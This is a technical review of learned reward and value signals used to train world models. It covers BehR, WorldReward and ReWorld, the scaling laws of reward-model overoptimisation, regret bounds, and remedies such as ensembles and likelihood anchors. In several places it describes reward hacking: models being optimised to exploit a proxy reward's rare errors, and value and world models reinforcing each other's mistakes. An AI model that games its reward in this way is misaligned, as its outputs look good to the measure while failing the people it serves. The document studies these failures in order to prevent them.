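Agents that trained with RWML and then on task success reached 87.9% on ALFWorld and 43.7% on τ² Bench, compared with 81.0% and 38.0% for agents that trained on task success alone.

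### Would the agent do the same thing?

In *Beyond State Consistency*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reward a world model for predicting a state in which an agent would act the same way as in the real state. This behaviour consistency reward, or BehR, requires a log of transitions and a frozen language model that serves as a reference agent.

1. Take a logged transition to a real state $s'$, and the action $a'$ that the logged agent took next.
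2. Ask the reference agent how probable $a'$ is after the real state. Average the log-probability over the action's tokens to get $\bar\ell_{\text{real}}$.
3. Do the same with the predicted state to get $\bar\ell_{\text{pred}}$.
4. Penalise the difference in either direction:

$$R = -\big|\,\bar\ell_{\text{pred}} - \bar\ell_{\text{real}}\,\big|$$

GRPO receives $e^R$, which lies between 0 and 1. For a one-token action, $e^R$ is the smaller of the two probabilities divided by the larger.

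Suppose an online shopper clicks on a blue shirt, and the reference agent gives that click a probability of 0.6 on the real page.

| Predicted page | Probability of the logged click | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the real page | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Blue shirt missing | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Blue shirt is the only product | 0.90 | 0.67 |

A one-sided reward that increased with click probability would be highest for the last page, where the right choice is easier than in reality. The symmetric reward penalises this kind of error. However, it detects an error only if the error changes the probability of the logged action. If the world model wrongly lowers the shirt's price but the reference agent would have clicked on it with the same probability at the real price, the reward is still 1.

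Value equivalence treats two states as interchangeable if they have the same value, whereas BehR compares how an agent acts in them. A predicted state with an intact bridge and one with a waiting ferry could be equally valuable, but they require different actions, so BehR would distinguish them. But it may ignore a difference in value that doesn't change the reference agent's actions.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the BehR reward picks out important errors by altering 100 recorded observations. BehR's average score (higher is better) was 0.763 when they removed irrelevant content and 0.100 when they removed the object the agent needed next. Word overlap gave the opposite ranking, scoring 0.803 for removing irrelevant content and 0.961 for removing the needed object, because the object took up few words. GPT-4o also ranked the two changes incorrectly when it judged the text without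 seeing the next action. However, BehR is not perfectly selective, since its score fell to 0.671 when the content was only shuffled.

The symmetric gap doesn't preserve probabilities. In the logs, the robot walks on if the bridge holds and swims if it collapses. Suppose the reference agent gives the appropriate action a probability of 0.9 and the other one 0.1. A wrong prediction earns a reward of 1/9, and the expected reward is about $0.644 - 0.178\,q$. Training again favours always predicting a collapse, and the KL weight of 0.001 that Huang and colleagues used would do little to prevent this.

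Huang and colleagues tested the models with deterministic decoding, so their experiments cannot show whether this happened. The supervised model had little variety to lose anyway, since the researchers had to raise the sampling temperature to 1.3 before its predictions differed enough for GRPO to compare them.

### The replay test

An agent may succeed in a world model only because the world model is wrong. Huang and colleagues checked for this using 200 tasks each from WebShop, a simulated online shop, and TextWorld, a text adventure game. They ran each agent in the real environment and in the world model, then replayed the actions from the world model in the real environment. Their main measure is the share of tasks the agent solved directly in the real environment that it also solved in the replay.

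The table gives this measure for WebShop. All three world models started from the same supervised model. Two were then trained with GRPO, one using word overlap as the reward and the other using BehR.

| Agent | Supervised only | Word-overlap reward | BehR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.345 | 0.310 | 0.483 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.455 | 0.424 | 0.485 |
| GPT-4o | 0.760 | 0.763 | 0.840 |
| GPT-5 | 0.730 | 0.740 | 0.740 |

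These shares are based on few tasks. Qwen3-8B solved only 29 of the 200 tasks in the real shop, so its improvement amounts to four tasks. Qwen3-32B gained one task and GPT-4o about three.

On TextWorld, BehR raised the share from 0.678 to 0.730 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.500 to 0.536 for Qwen3-32B. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were already at or near 1 and did not change. Huang and colleagues repeated both sets of tests with a Llama world model. Across the 16 combinations of agent, environment and starting model, BehR beat the supervised model in 13 and tied in 3.

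Huang and colleagues report a sign test with a p-value of about 0.0002 for this pattern. The test treats the 16 results as independent, but they come from only four BehR training runs, one for each environment and starting model. A lucky run would improve the results for all four agents at once. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they trained each setting only once and so cannot measure the variation between runs. The consistent direction is encouraging, but the p-value overstates the evidence.

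The largest improvement was in false successes, where an agent solves a task only in the world model. Qwen3-0.6B, the weakest agent, solved none of the TextWorld tasks in the real game but appeared to solve 42.5% of them in the supervised world model. With BehR, this fell to 9.5%. For Qwen3-1.7B, false successes fell from 34.5% to 17.0%. The symmetric gap may explain part of the drop, but the TextWorld model also became more accurate overall, with exact matches rising from 64.7% to 73.1%. A comparison with a one-sided reward would help separate the two causes.

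A world model can contain large errors even when an agent succeeds about as often in it as in the real environment. Qwen3-32B solved 97% of the TextWorld tasks in the real game and 99.5% in the BehR world model. But when Huang and colleagues replayed its world-model actions in the real game, only 52% of the tasks succeeded.

However, an agent might still succeed in the real environment after a failed replay, because the replay uses a fixed list of actions and the agent cannot react when the environment differs from the prediction. If the world model puts a key in the wrong drawer, the replay fails, but an agent in the real game could look in another drawer. The test therefore checks strictly whether a plan carries over, but measures less directly how well the agent would do.

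BehR did not remove optimism everywhere. GPT-5 solved 39% of the WebShop tasks in the real shop and 39% in the supervised world model, but 43.5% in the BehR model. The reward also cannot score the last step of an episode, because no action follows it. That step includes the shop's signal that a purchase is complete. In tests with four smaller agents, none of the real WebShop episodes reached the 50-step limit, but more than 80% of those in the BehR model did. The supervised model had the same problem, so BehR didn't cause it. Huang and colleagues blame it partly on the world models' failure to reproduce the completion signal and partly on agents getting stuck in loops.

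The size of the benefit also depends on the pairing of reference agent and tested agent. The main WebShop results used Qwen3-8B as the reference, and it was also one of the tested agents. When Huang and colleagues replaced it with Ministral-3-8B, the share for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.483 to 0.345, the same as without BehR, while the share for Qwen3-32B rose from 0.485 to 0.576. With Llama 3.1 8B as the reference, only Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o improved on the supervised model, and only slightly. No replacement did worse than the supervised model.

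A final test used the WebShop world models for planning. Looking ahead with the supervised world model raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 14.5% to 24.0%, and the BehR-trained model raised it to 25.5%. GPT-4o's rate rose from 19.0% to 26.0% with the supervised model and to 26.5% with the BehR-trained one. Most of the improvement came from having a world model at all. Out of 200 tasks, BehR training added three successes for Qwen3-8B and one for GPT-4o.

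### Learned preferences for video

When a video world model follows a user's camera commands, there is often no recording to compare its output with, because nobody filmed that route through that scene. Developers therefore need rewards that can be computed without a reference recording.

*WorldReward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes two common kinds of reward for video world models. One estimates the camera's path from the generated frames and compares it with the user's commands, but doesn't measure flicker or other visual faults. The other scores individual frames for visual appeal, so it can miss inconsistencies between frames. An earlier system, WorldCompass, combines the two.

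WorldReward replaces both with a vision-language model that compares two videos made from the same image and commands.

1. Divide both videos into chunks of four camera actions.
2. Show the model the original image, the start, middle and end frames of each action, and a close comparison of each action's first and last frames.
3. Ask it which video follows the commands better and which looks better, allowing ties.
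4. Count the chunks that each video wins, separately for commands and for visual quality.

Gemini 3.1 Pro made the initial judgements for the training data. An agent built on GPT-5.5 then audited them with software tools, and people reviewed samples the agent had revised. Wang and colleagues found that the audit accounted for most of the improvement over simply copying Gemini's judgements.

Wang and colleagues checked their reward model, WorldReward, against human preferences for 760 pairs of videos. WorldReward matched people's preferences more often than any competing method, beating GPT-5.5 by 3.4 percentage points on following commands, 1.5 on appearance and 3.6 on motion. They then used it to train HY-WorldPlay 1.5, a video world model. They report that the trained model followed commands better and produced better-looking videos than both the original and a version trained with WorldCompass,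 over short and long videos.

Ratings by GPT-5.5 and by human evaluators both confirmed these gains. The human ratings are better evidence, because GPT-5.5 helped prepare the reward model's training data and may share the reward model's mistakes. The check on 760 pairs is limited evidence of how well the reward works in training, because its videos came from existing world models. A model trained on the reward may learn to produce videos with faults that were rare in the reward model's training data.

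Counting chunks also ignores how serious an error is. Suppose one video is slightly sharper than the other in two chunks, but the bridge vanishes in a third, and all the other chunks are ties. That video wins by two votes to one, whereas a value-aware loss might count the missing bridge as by far the largest error.

WorldReward rates quality rather than value, but its ratings can still favour some outcomes. It checks for abrupt changes in geometry and damage to the structure of the original scene, which usually indicate a fault in a generated video. A real collapse would look much the same. If WorldReward penalised it, training would push $q$ upwards even though nobody intended to reward good outcomes. This risk is smaller for videos of a camera moving through a static scene than for videos of robots manipulating objects.

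### When the reward is task completion

ReWorld, a system for robot world models, comes closer to rewarding value directly. Wang and colleagues describe training its reward model on four aspects of a video: physical realism, task completion, visual quality and whether the robot's body behaves plausibly.

Rewarding task completion makes sense if the input is an instruction such as "cross the river" and the output is a plan, because the model should show a way to succeed. If the input is a fixed sequence of actions, however, the same reward is a value bonus that rewards the world model for showing success even when those actions would fail.

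Combining a completion reward with a match reward doesn't produce a compromise. If completion has weight $w$, the expected reward on the bridge is

$$0.6 - 0.2\,q + w\,q$$

This is a straight line in $q$, so its maximum is at one end. The world model learns to predict that the bridge always collapses when $w$ is below 0.2, and that it always holds when $w$ is above 0.2. No weight makes 0.4 the best prediction, although a KL penalty can keep $q$ between the two ends.

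A model that rates task completion could still help to train an accurate world model if it also rated what really happened. Let $V$ be its rating, $\hat s'_i$ one of the group's predictions, and $\bar V_{-i}$ the average rating of the other predictions. The corrected value-aware loss for two samples suggests this reward:

$$R_i = -\big(V(\hat s'_i) - V(s')\big)\big(\bar V_{-i} - V(s')\big)$$

In the bridge example, "holds" earns $-0.6\,q$ on average and "collapses" earns $-0.4\,(1-q)$. These are equal at $q = 0.4$, and training pushes $q$ back towards that value from either side. As with the corrected match reward, the developer would have to leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

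## How a learned shaping signal goes wrong

A learned shaping signal can misdirect a world model's training in several ways. The world model may learn to produce predictions that the signal wrongly scores highly, or the value model and the world model may reinforce each other's errors. A reward that is correct on average in the real environment may become wrong as the world model changes. The signal may also measure the wrong goal.

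### Training finds the signal's mistakes

Suppose thick fog covers the bridge in one recorded state out of 1,000. The robot cannot cross in fog, so the true value is 0, but the value model was trained on few such states and assigns them a value of 2. In all other states, it correctly assigns 1 if the bridge holds and 0 if it collapses, so its average error over the recorded states is only 0.002.

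The table shows the effect of training the world model with a value bonus and a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ towards a reference model. The reference model predicts fog with probability 0.001, "holds" with 0.4 and "collapses" with 0.599.

| KL weight $\beta$ | Predicted chance of fog | Average rating of predictions | Their average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
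| 0.2 | 0.27 | 1.26 | 0.72 |
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 1.98 | 0.02 |

As the penalty weakens, the rating and the true value at first rise together. Once the penalty is too weak, the rating keeps rising while the true value collapses. This is overoptimisation, which comes from training too hard on an imperfect signal. A value bonus also biases the model's predictions without overoptimisation. Even at $\beta = 0.2$, where the predicted states are most valuable, the model predicts "holds" 72% of the time for a bridge that holds 40% of the time.

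Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in language models that answer prompts. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They used its preferences to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.

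Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score closely followed one of two curves, depending on the method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ outputs and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. For example, if $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the gold score under best-of-$n$ peaks at a KL divergence of 4 and falls back to its starting value at 16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

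Larger proxies and more preference data improved gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, and its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one's.

Selection explains part of the gap between the two scores. An output can score highly because it is good or because the proxy overrates it, so selecting for high scores favors both kinds of output. If the true scores and the proxy's errors are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any gain in the proxy score is real. Such errors would slow the rise in the gold score but never make it fall. Since the gold score did fall, the proxies must also have made other kinds of errors, such as the large, rare error about fog.

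*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, and the curve for reinforcement learning also fits their results. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their theory, the gain in true reward is at most

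$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true rewards, $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the fraction of all possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. With $p = 0.01$, 10,000 comparisons allow a gain of up to $3.3\sigma$, and a million allow up to $4.5\sigma$. A hundred times as much data raises the limit on the gain by only about 37%. The permitted KL divergence should grow no faster than the logarithm of $M$, because allowing more divergence adds risk without raising the limit.

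Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The theory assumes that the true rewards of different outputs are independent, which is less plausible for a world model because similar predicted states usually have similar values.

A reward model that reasons before judging may not be safer. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that judges that answered directly generally produced better language models than judges that reasoned first. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not explain the gap. In one of the successful runs with a direct judge, 94% of the outputs began with the same line. A world model that lost variety in this way could no longer represent the probabilities of different outcomes.

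### Low error without low regret

Regret is the value lost by optimising the learned signal instead of the true one. With no KL penalty, the value bonus leads the world model to predict fog every time. The predicted states then have a true value of 0, when predicting "holds" would have given 1. The regret is therefore 1, the largest possible, even though the value model's average error is 0.002. If fog covered one recorded state in a million, the average error would fall to 0.000002 and the regret would still be 1.

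Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. However low an average error a developer requires, some data distributions allow a reward model to meet that requirement and still cause high regret. They showed that similar problems persist with regularisation, including KL penalties.

They also proved that a small enough error does guarantee low regret for a fixed data distribution that covers every possible transition. When fog makes up one state in 1,000, an average error well below 0.001 would keep the fog's rating below 1, so "holds" would win. But the error has to be small compared with the frequency of the rarest state that training might exploit, and a developer seldom knows that frequency.

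Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give a bound that makes this dependence explicit. Their distance, EPIC, compares two reward functions after removing differences in scale and potential-based shaping. If the EPIC distance between a learned reward and the true reward $R$ is $D$, the regret is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\|R\|_2\,D}{1-\gamma}$$

$\|R\|_2$ measures the size of the true reward. $K$ measures coverage, not KL divergence. It must be at least as large as the highest ratio between how often an optimised policy makes a transition and how often that transition occurs in the data used for the comparison. A model that always predicts fog predicts it 1,000 times as often as it occurs in the data, so $K$ is at least 1,000 and the bound is correspondingly loose.

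Once the signal has distorted the world model, a planner can exploit the world model too. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a case where one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real environment. A model with $q = 0.72$ reverses the true ranking of crossing the bridge and taking a detour worth 0.5.

The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when the planner can vary its action probabilities freely, unless the model ranks every policy correctly or rates them all equally. Because a reversal may reduce performance very little, the paper also defines a version that ignores small reversals and derives a planning horizon within which larger ones cannot occur.

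### When the two models confirm each other

Suppose the robot has to cross two bridges in a row, both of the same design, and reaching the far bank is worth 1. Each bridge holds with probability 0.4, and the world model uses a single probability $q$ for both. The true value of reaching the second bridge is 0.4, the chance that it holds.

The developer adds a bonus for predicting that the first bridge holds, equal to 2 times the estimated value $V$ of reaching the second. The prediction settles where

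$$q - 0.4 = 2V\,q(1-q)$$

With the true value, $V = 0.4$, this gives $q \approx 0.593$. If the value model then trains on the world model's predictions, its estimate of the value of reaching the second bridge rises to 0.593, because the world model now predicts that the bridge holds with that probability. This increases the bonus, so the next round of training raises $q$ again.

| Round | Value estimate $V$ | Prediction $q$ | Estimated value of the whole route, $q^2$ |
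|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.593 | 0.35 |
| 2 | 0.593 | 0.664 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.664 | 0.686 | 0.47 |
| Limit | 0.695 | 0.695 | 0.48 |

The route is really worth $0.4^2 = 0.16$. If a detour is worth 0.4, the robot takes it after the first round but wrongly chooses the bridges from the second round on. The value model's training error would not reveal the problem, because its estimates match the world model's predictions perfectly.

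In some cases the result depends on the initial value estimate, so a temporary overestimate can become permanent. Suppose each bridge holds only 5% of the time and the bonus weight is 4. Then $q$ settles near 0.07 if the initial estimate is below about 0.29, but climbs to about 0.64 if it is above that.

Farquhar, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Consistent Models and Values*, deliberately trained the two models to agree. In addition to the usual losses on real data, they penalised violations of the Bellman equation along imagined sequences:

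$$\big(\hat r + \gamma \hat v(s') - \hat v(s)\big)^2$$

The most obvious version, which let training adjust every part of this expression, performed poorly on the puzzle game Sokoban and five Atari games. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that the models came to agree in trivial ways, for example by predicting zero rewards and zero values everywhere. Another version, which treated $\hat r + \gamma \hat v(s')$ as a fixed target, learned faster than the baseline in five of the six games, and a later test on 57 Atari games showed a modest improvement.

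So training the models to agree can help if real data also constrain them. But in small random environments, a noisy initial reward model did more damage under this method than under one that updated only the values. Errors in the reward could spread to the transition model and from there back to the values. None of these losses rewarded good outcomes, so the experiments show how errors spread between models but don't test the upward drift in the bridge example.

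*Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (Aminmansour, Jafferjee and Imani, 2020) studied Dyna agents, which have only one half of the loop. They train their value function on simulated experience but do not use the values to train the world model. Updating a real state's value towards that of a simulated state can mislead the agent, because the simulated state's value may be arbitrary. The paper proposed simulating backwards from real states and updating the simulated states' values towards those of the real ones. Its experiments supported this explanation of how agents are misled and suggested that the backward method copes better with model errors.

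### A reward that is right only on average

Some learned rewards score the state, action and next state together. Such a reward can have the correct average even if its individual scores are wrong. Suppose the true reward for crossing a bridge is 1 if the bridge holds and 0 if it collapses, but the learned reward is −0.5 if it holds and 1 if it collapses. If the real bridge holds with probability 0.4, the learned reward averages $0.4 \times (-0.5) + 0.6 \times 1 = 0.4$, the same as the true reward.

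| World model's $q$ | Average true reward | Average learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

A robot that learned from real crossings with this reward would choose correctly between the bridge and the detour. But if the same reward were used as a bonus in training the world model, it would favour predicting a collapse.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call this kind of change S′-redistribution, because it moves reward between possible next states without changing the average. They prove that it does not change Q-values. A developer who infers a reward only from how good each action is on average therefore cannot determine the scores of individual next states.

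They also show how badly such a reward can transfer. Wherever a second set of transition probabilities differs from the first, the reward can be redistributed to have any average under the second. For example, rewards of 58 for "holds" and −38 for "collapses" average 0.4 on the real bridge but 10 in a world model with $q = 0.5$. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the result to the advantages of actions under the optimal policy.

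While a world model is training, its transition probabilities differ from the real environment's and change with every update. However, the theorem allows arbitrarily large rewards. With the rewards of −0.5 and 1, the error in the average is $2.5\,|q - 0.4|$, so it stays small as long as the world model is accurate.

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies for any transition probabilities, as long as it follows the rules for terminal potentials. Multiplying the reward by a positive number does too. Gleave and colleagues therefore treat rewards as equivalent if they differ only in these two ways.

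Tests in a single environment can miss unsafe changes. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks A first but C above B. The agent behaves perfectly as long as it can reach A. If A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst option.

The type of training data matters too. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited noisy comparisons of possible trajectory fragments can determine the reward for every possible transition, if people's mistakes follow the assumed pattern. In the bridge example, people would have to compare "holds" with "collapses" directly. A value model trained separately on standing and collapsed bridges also avoids the problem, at least for states in its data.

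Measuring the distance to a trusted reward is less reliable. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC evaluates learned rewards outside their training distribution, where they may be inaccurate. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of EPIC's type is sound, meaning that none can bound the regret in proportion to the range of possible returns. The large rewards above show why this is difficult, since lowering the reward for "holds" only slightly, from 58 to 56, moves the average on the real bridge from 0.4 to −0.4.

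### Accurate about the wrong things

A reward or value signal is misspecified when it measures something other than what its designer intended. More data does not fix this, because it only makes the value model estimate the wrong quantity more accurately.

The effect of a flawed shaping signal on the world model depends on how the signal enters training. A correctly applied potential leaves the best prediction unchanged, even if the potential is based on the wrong goal. A value bonus biases the predictions, but further likelihood training without the bonus can remove the bias where there is enough data. A value-aware loss causes a more lasting problem because the model may never learn the facts that the correct goal depends on.

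Suppose the robot carries medicine and can cross by an upstream or a downstream bridge, each of which holds with probability 0.4. Water soaks the medicine on 90% of successful upstream crossings and 10% of successful downstream ones. The original reward is 1 for any arrival, so both crossings have a value of 0.4, and a value-aware model can represent the results of both with the same latent state.

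Later, the developer notices the mistake and rewards only dry deliveries. The true values are now 0.04 upstream and 0.36 downstream. But a new value model trained on the old world model's latent states receives the same input for both bridges. With equal data from each, its best prediction for both is the average, 0.2, so its predictions don't favor the downstream bridge.

Training the value model for longer cannot recover the difference. The developer has to retrain the world model on records that show whether the medicine got wet. Retraining may need no new crossings if the developer kept the original images, but if only the latent states remain, the robot has to collect the data again.

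The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Using probes, Vakalis found that a model trained on one value target represented little else, unless it also reconstructed images in which the other facts were visible. A direct test would be to correct the goal partway through training and measure how much new data the model needed to recover, compared with a model trained by likelihood from the start.

### Comparing the remedies

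Each remedy below addresses some of these problems and leaves others untouched.

| Remedy | Exploited mistakes | Mutual confirmation | Changing dynamics | Wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood anchor | limits | limits | limits | preserves other information |
| Value model trained only on real data | no effect | prevents | no effect | no effect |
| Pessimistic ensemble | limits | little effect | little effect | no effect |
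| Clipped or binary reward | limits | little effect | limits | no effect |
| Reward model revised during training | limits | may worsen | depends on the new labels | depends on the new labels |
| Checks on real transitions | can detect | can detect | can detect | cannot detect |

### Limiting the signal's influence

A likelihood anchor is a likelihood loss on real transitions that is kept alongside the value signal. In the example of two bridges in a row, giving the likelihood ten times as much weight reduces the final $q$ from 0.695 to about 0.42. It also almost stops the feedback, as re-estimating the value in the world model increases the bias by about 5% instead of about 50%.

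*Optimistic World Models* provides the most direct evidence. It adds a value-based term to DreamerV3's usual losses, which makes imagined transitions more likely when they lead to better results than the value model expected. With a weight of 0.0001 on this term, the mean score on Atari 100k rose from 97% to 153% of human performance. The benefit is less general than this mean suggests, because two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for almost all of the increase. The new agent scored higher in 14 games and lower in 11. On a task of swinging up a pole with sparse rewards, a weight of 0.1 made performance drastically worse, so it seems necessary to anchor the model strongly with the usual losses.

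Rigter and colleagues used the same kind of anchor when they trained a world model to be pessimistic. This anchor offers no protection for actions that are not in the data.

A KL penalty towards a reference model is a weaker anchor because it limits how far the model moves, whether or not the movement is an improvement. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. It did not produce a higher gold score at a given KL divergence, although they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

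Ensembles can help to identify mistakes that training might exploit. The developer trains several value models and uses the lowest rating, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. If three models rate fog at 2, 0.3 and −0.5, using the lowest rating turns the false bonus into a penalty. This fails if all three have learned the same mistake. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes ensembles as a practical way to reduce overoptimisation, and Aouad and colleagues cite several studies that support them. In one of those studies, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) concluded that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Pessimism, such as using the lowest rating, also has theoretical support. In work on learning from comparisons, Zhu and colleagues (2023) proved that a policy trained on a pessimistic estimate of the reward can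 succeed where one trained on the ordinary maximum-likelihood estimate fails, provided that the data cover the relevant behaviour.

Clipping the ratings limits how much any single mistake can add to the reward. If the developer caps ratings at 1, the bonus for fog is no larger than the bonus for "holds", and fog's predicted probability at $\beta = 0.1$ falls from 98% to about 0.25%. But states can still be overrated within the permitted range, and the bonus still pushes the prediction towards "holds".

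Clipping can also distort a potential-based reward. In the earlier example, the shaping rewards for "stays level, holds" were +0.5 and −0.9. Clipping each one to between −0.5 and +0.5 changes their total from −0.4 to 0, enough to make "holds" score higher than the more accurate prediction. A developer can avoid this by clipping the potential first and computing the rewards from the clipped values.

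Binary rewards remove the incentive to keep raising the score, but they also discard the difference between good and very good predictions. The evidence for them is limited. In the RWML experiments, a binary judge did less damage than a graded one on household tasks but did slightly worse than the graded one on customer service.

### Keeping the signal tied to real outcomes

Training the value model only on real experience breaks the feedback loop. In the two-bridge example, the estimated value of reaching the second bridge would stay at 0.4, and $q$ would stop at 0.593. Freezing a value model that is already accurate has the same effect until the policy changes and the values go out of date. Neither measure prevents training from exploiting the value model's existing mistakes, and a frozen model's mistakes are never corrected.

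A weaker precaution is to train the value model on real experience before using it. *Vision-Language Agents Can Learn in Their Own Latent Worlds* (2026) does this while holding the policy and the world model fixed, so that early policy updates do not depend on arbitrary values. A better starting estimate could matter a lot in cases like the bridges that hold 5% of the time, but it would not stop the gradual rise from 0.593 to 0.695 if the value model later trained on imagined outcomes.

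Revising the reward model during training can correct mistakes as they appear. This may be necessary because, as *EvoRS* (2026) explains, a reward that is accurate on a fixed set of outputs may not stay informative once the model's outputs change. In simulations with a gold reward model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that repeated retraining reduced overoptimisation, but the improvements began to level off after three rounds. Restarting from the original model in each round was the most robust approach, although it left less room for optimisation.

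The new labels have to be reliable. *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) retrains its reward model only on examples whose scores are consistent with the final outcome. Reliable labels are easier to get for world models, because each real transition shows what happened. But retraining the value model on imagined outcomes would strengthen the feedback loop. And if the world model predicts a state that never occurs, no real outcome can show its value, so the developer needs another way to label it.

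Developers can also compare the world model's predictions directly with recorded outcomes. *Dreamer-SAC* (2026), a paper on autonomous driving, started the world model from real states in 512 recorded trajectories and gave it the recorded actions. The model predicted severe penalties, such as those for collisions, too often. This helped explain why long imagined sequences produced biased values and worse driving.

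On the two bridges, 100 recorded crossings would be enough to show that a prediction of 0.593 is wrong. The observed frequency would have a standard error of about 0.05, which puts the prediction nearly four standard errors from the truth. With ten crossings, the gap would be only a little over one standard error and could easily be chance. Replaying old actions also provides little evidence about actions the robot has not tried.

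One response is to use imagined experience only where the world model has enough supporting data. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends this, but warns that this check does not show that real outcomes have improved. To show that, the robot has to act in the real environment, and someone has to judge the results by the intended goal. For example, a test of a medicine-delivery robot that only counted arrivals would miss cases where the medicine arrived wet.
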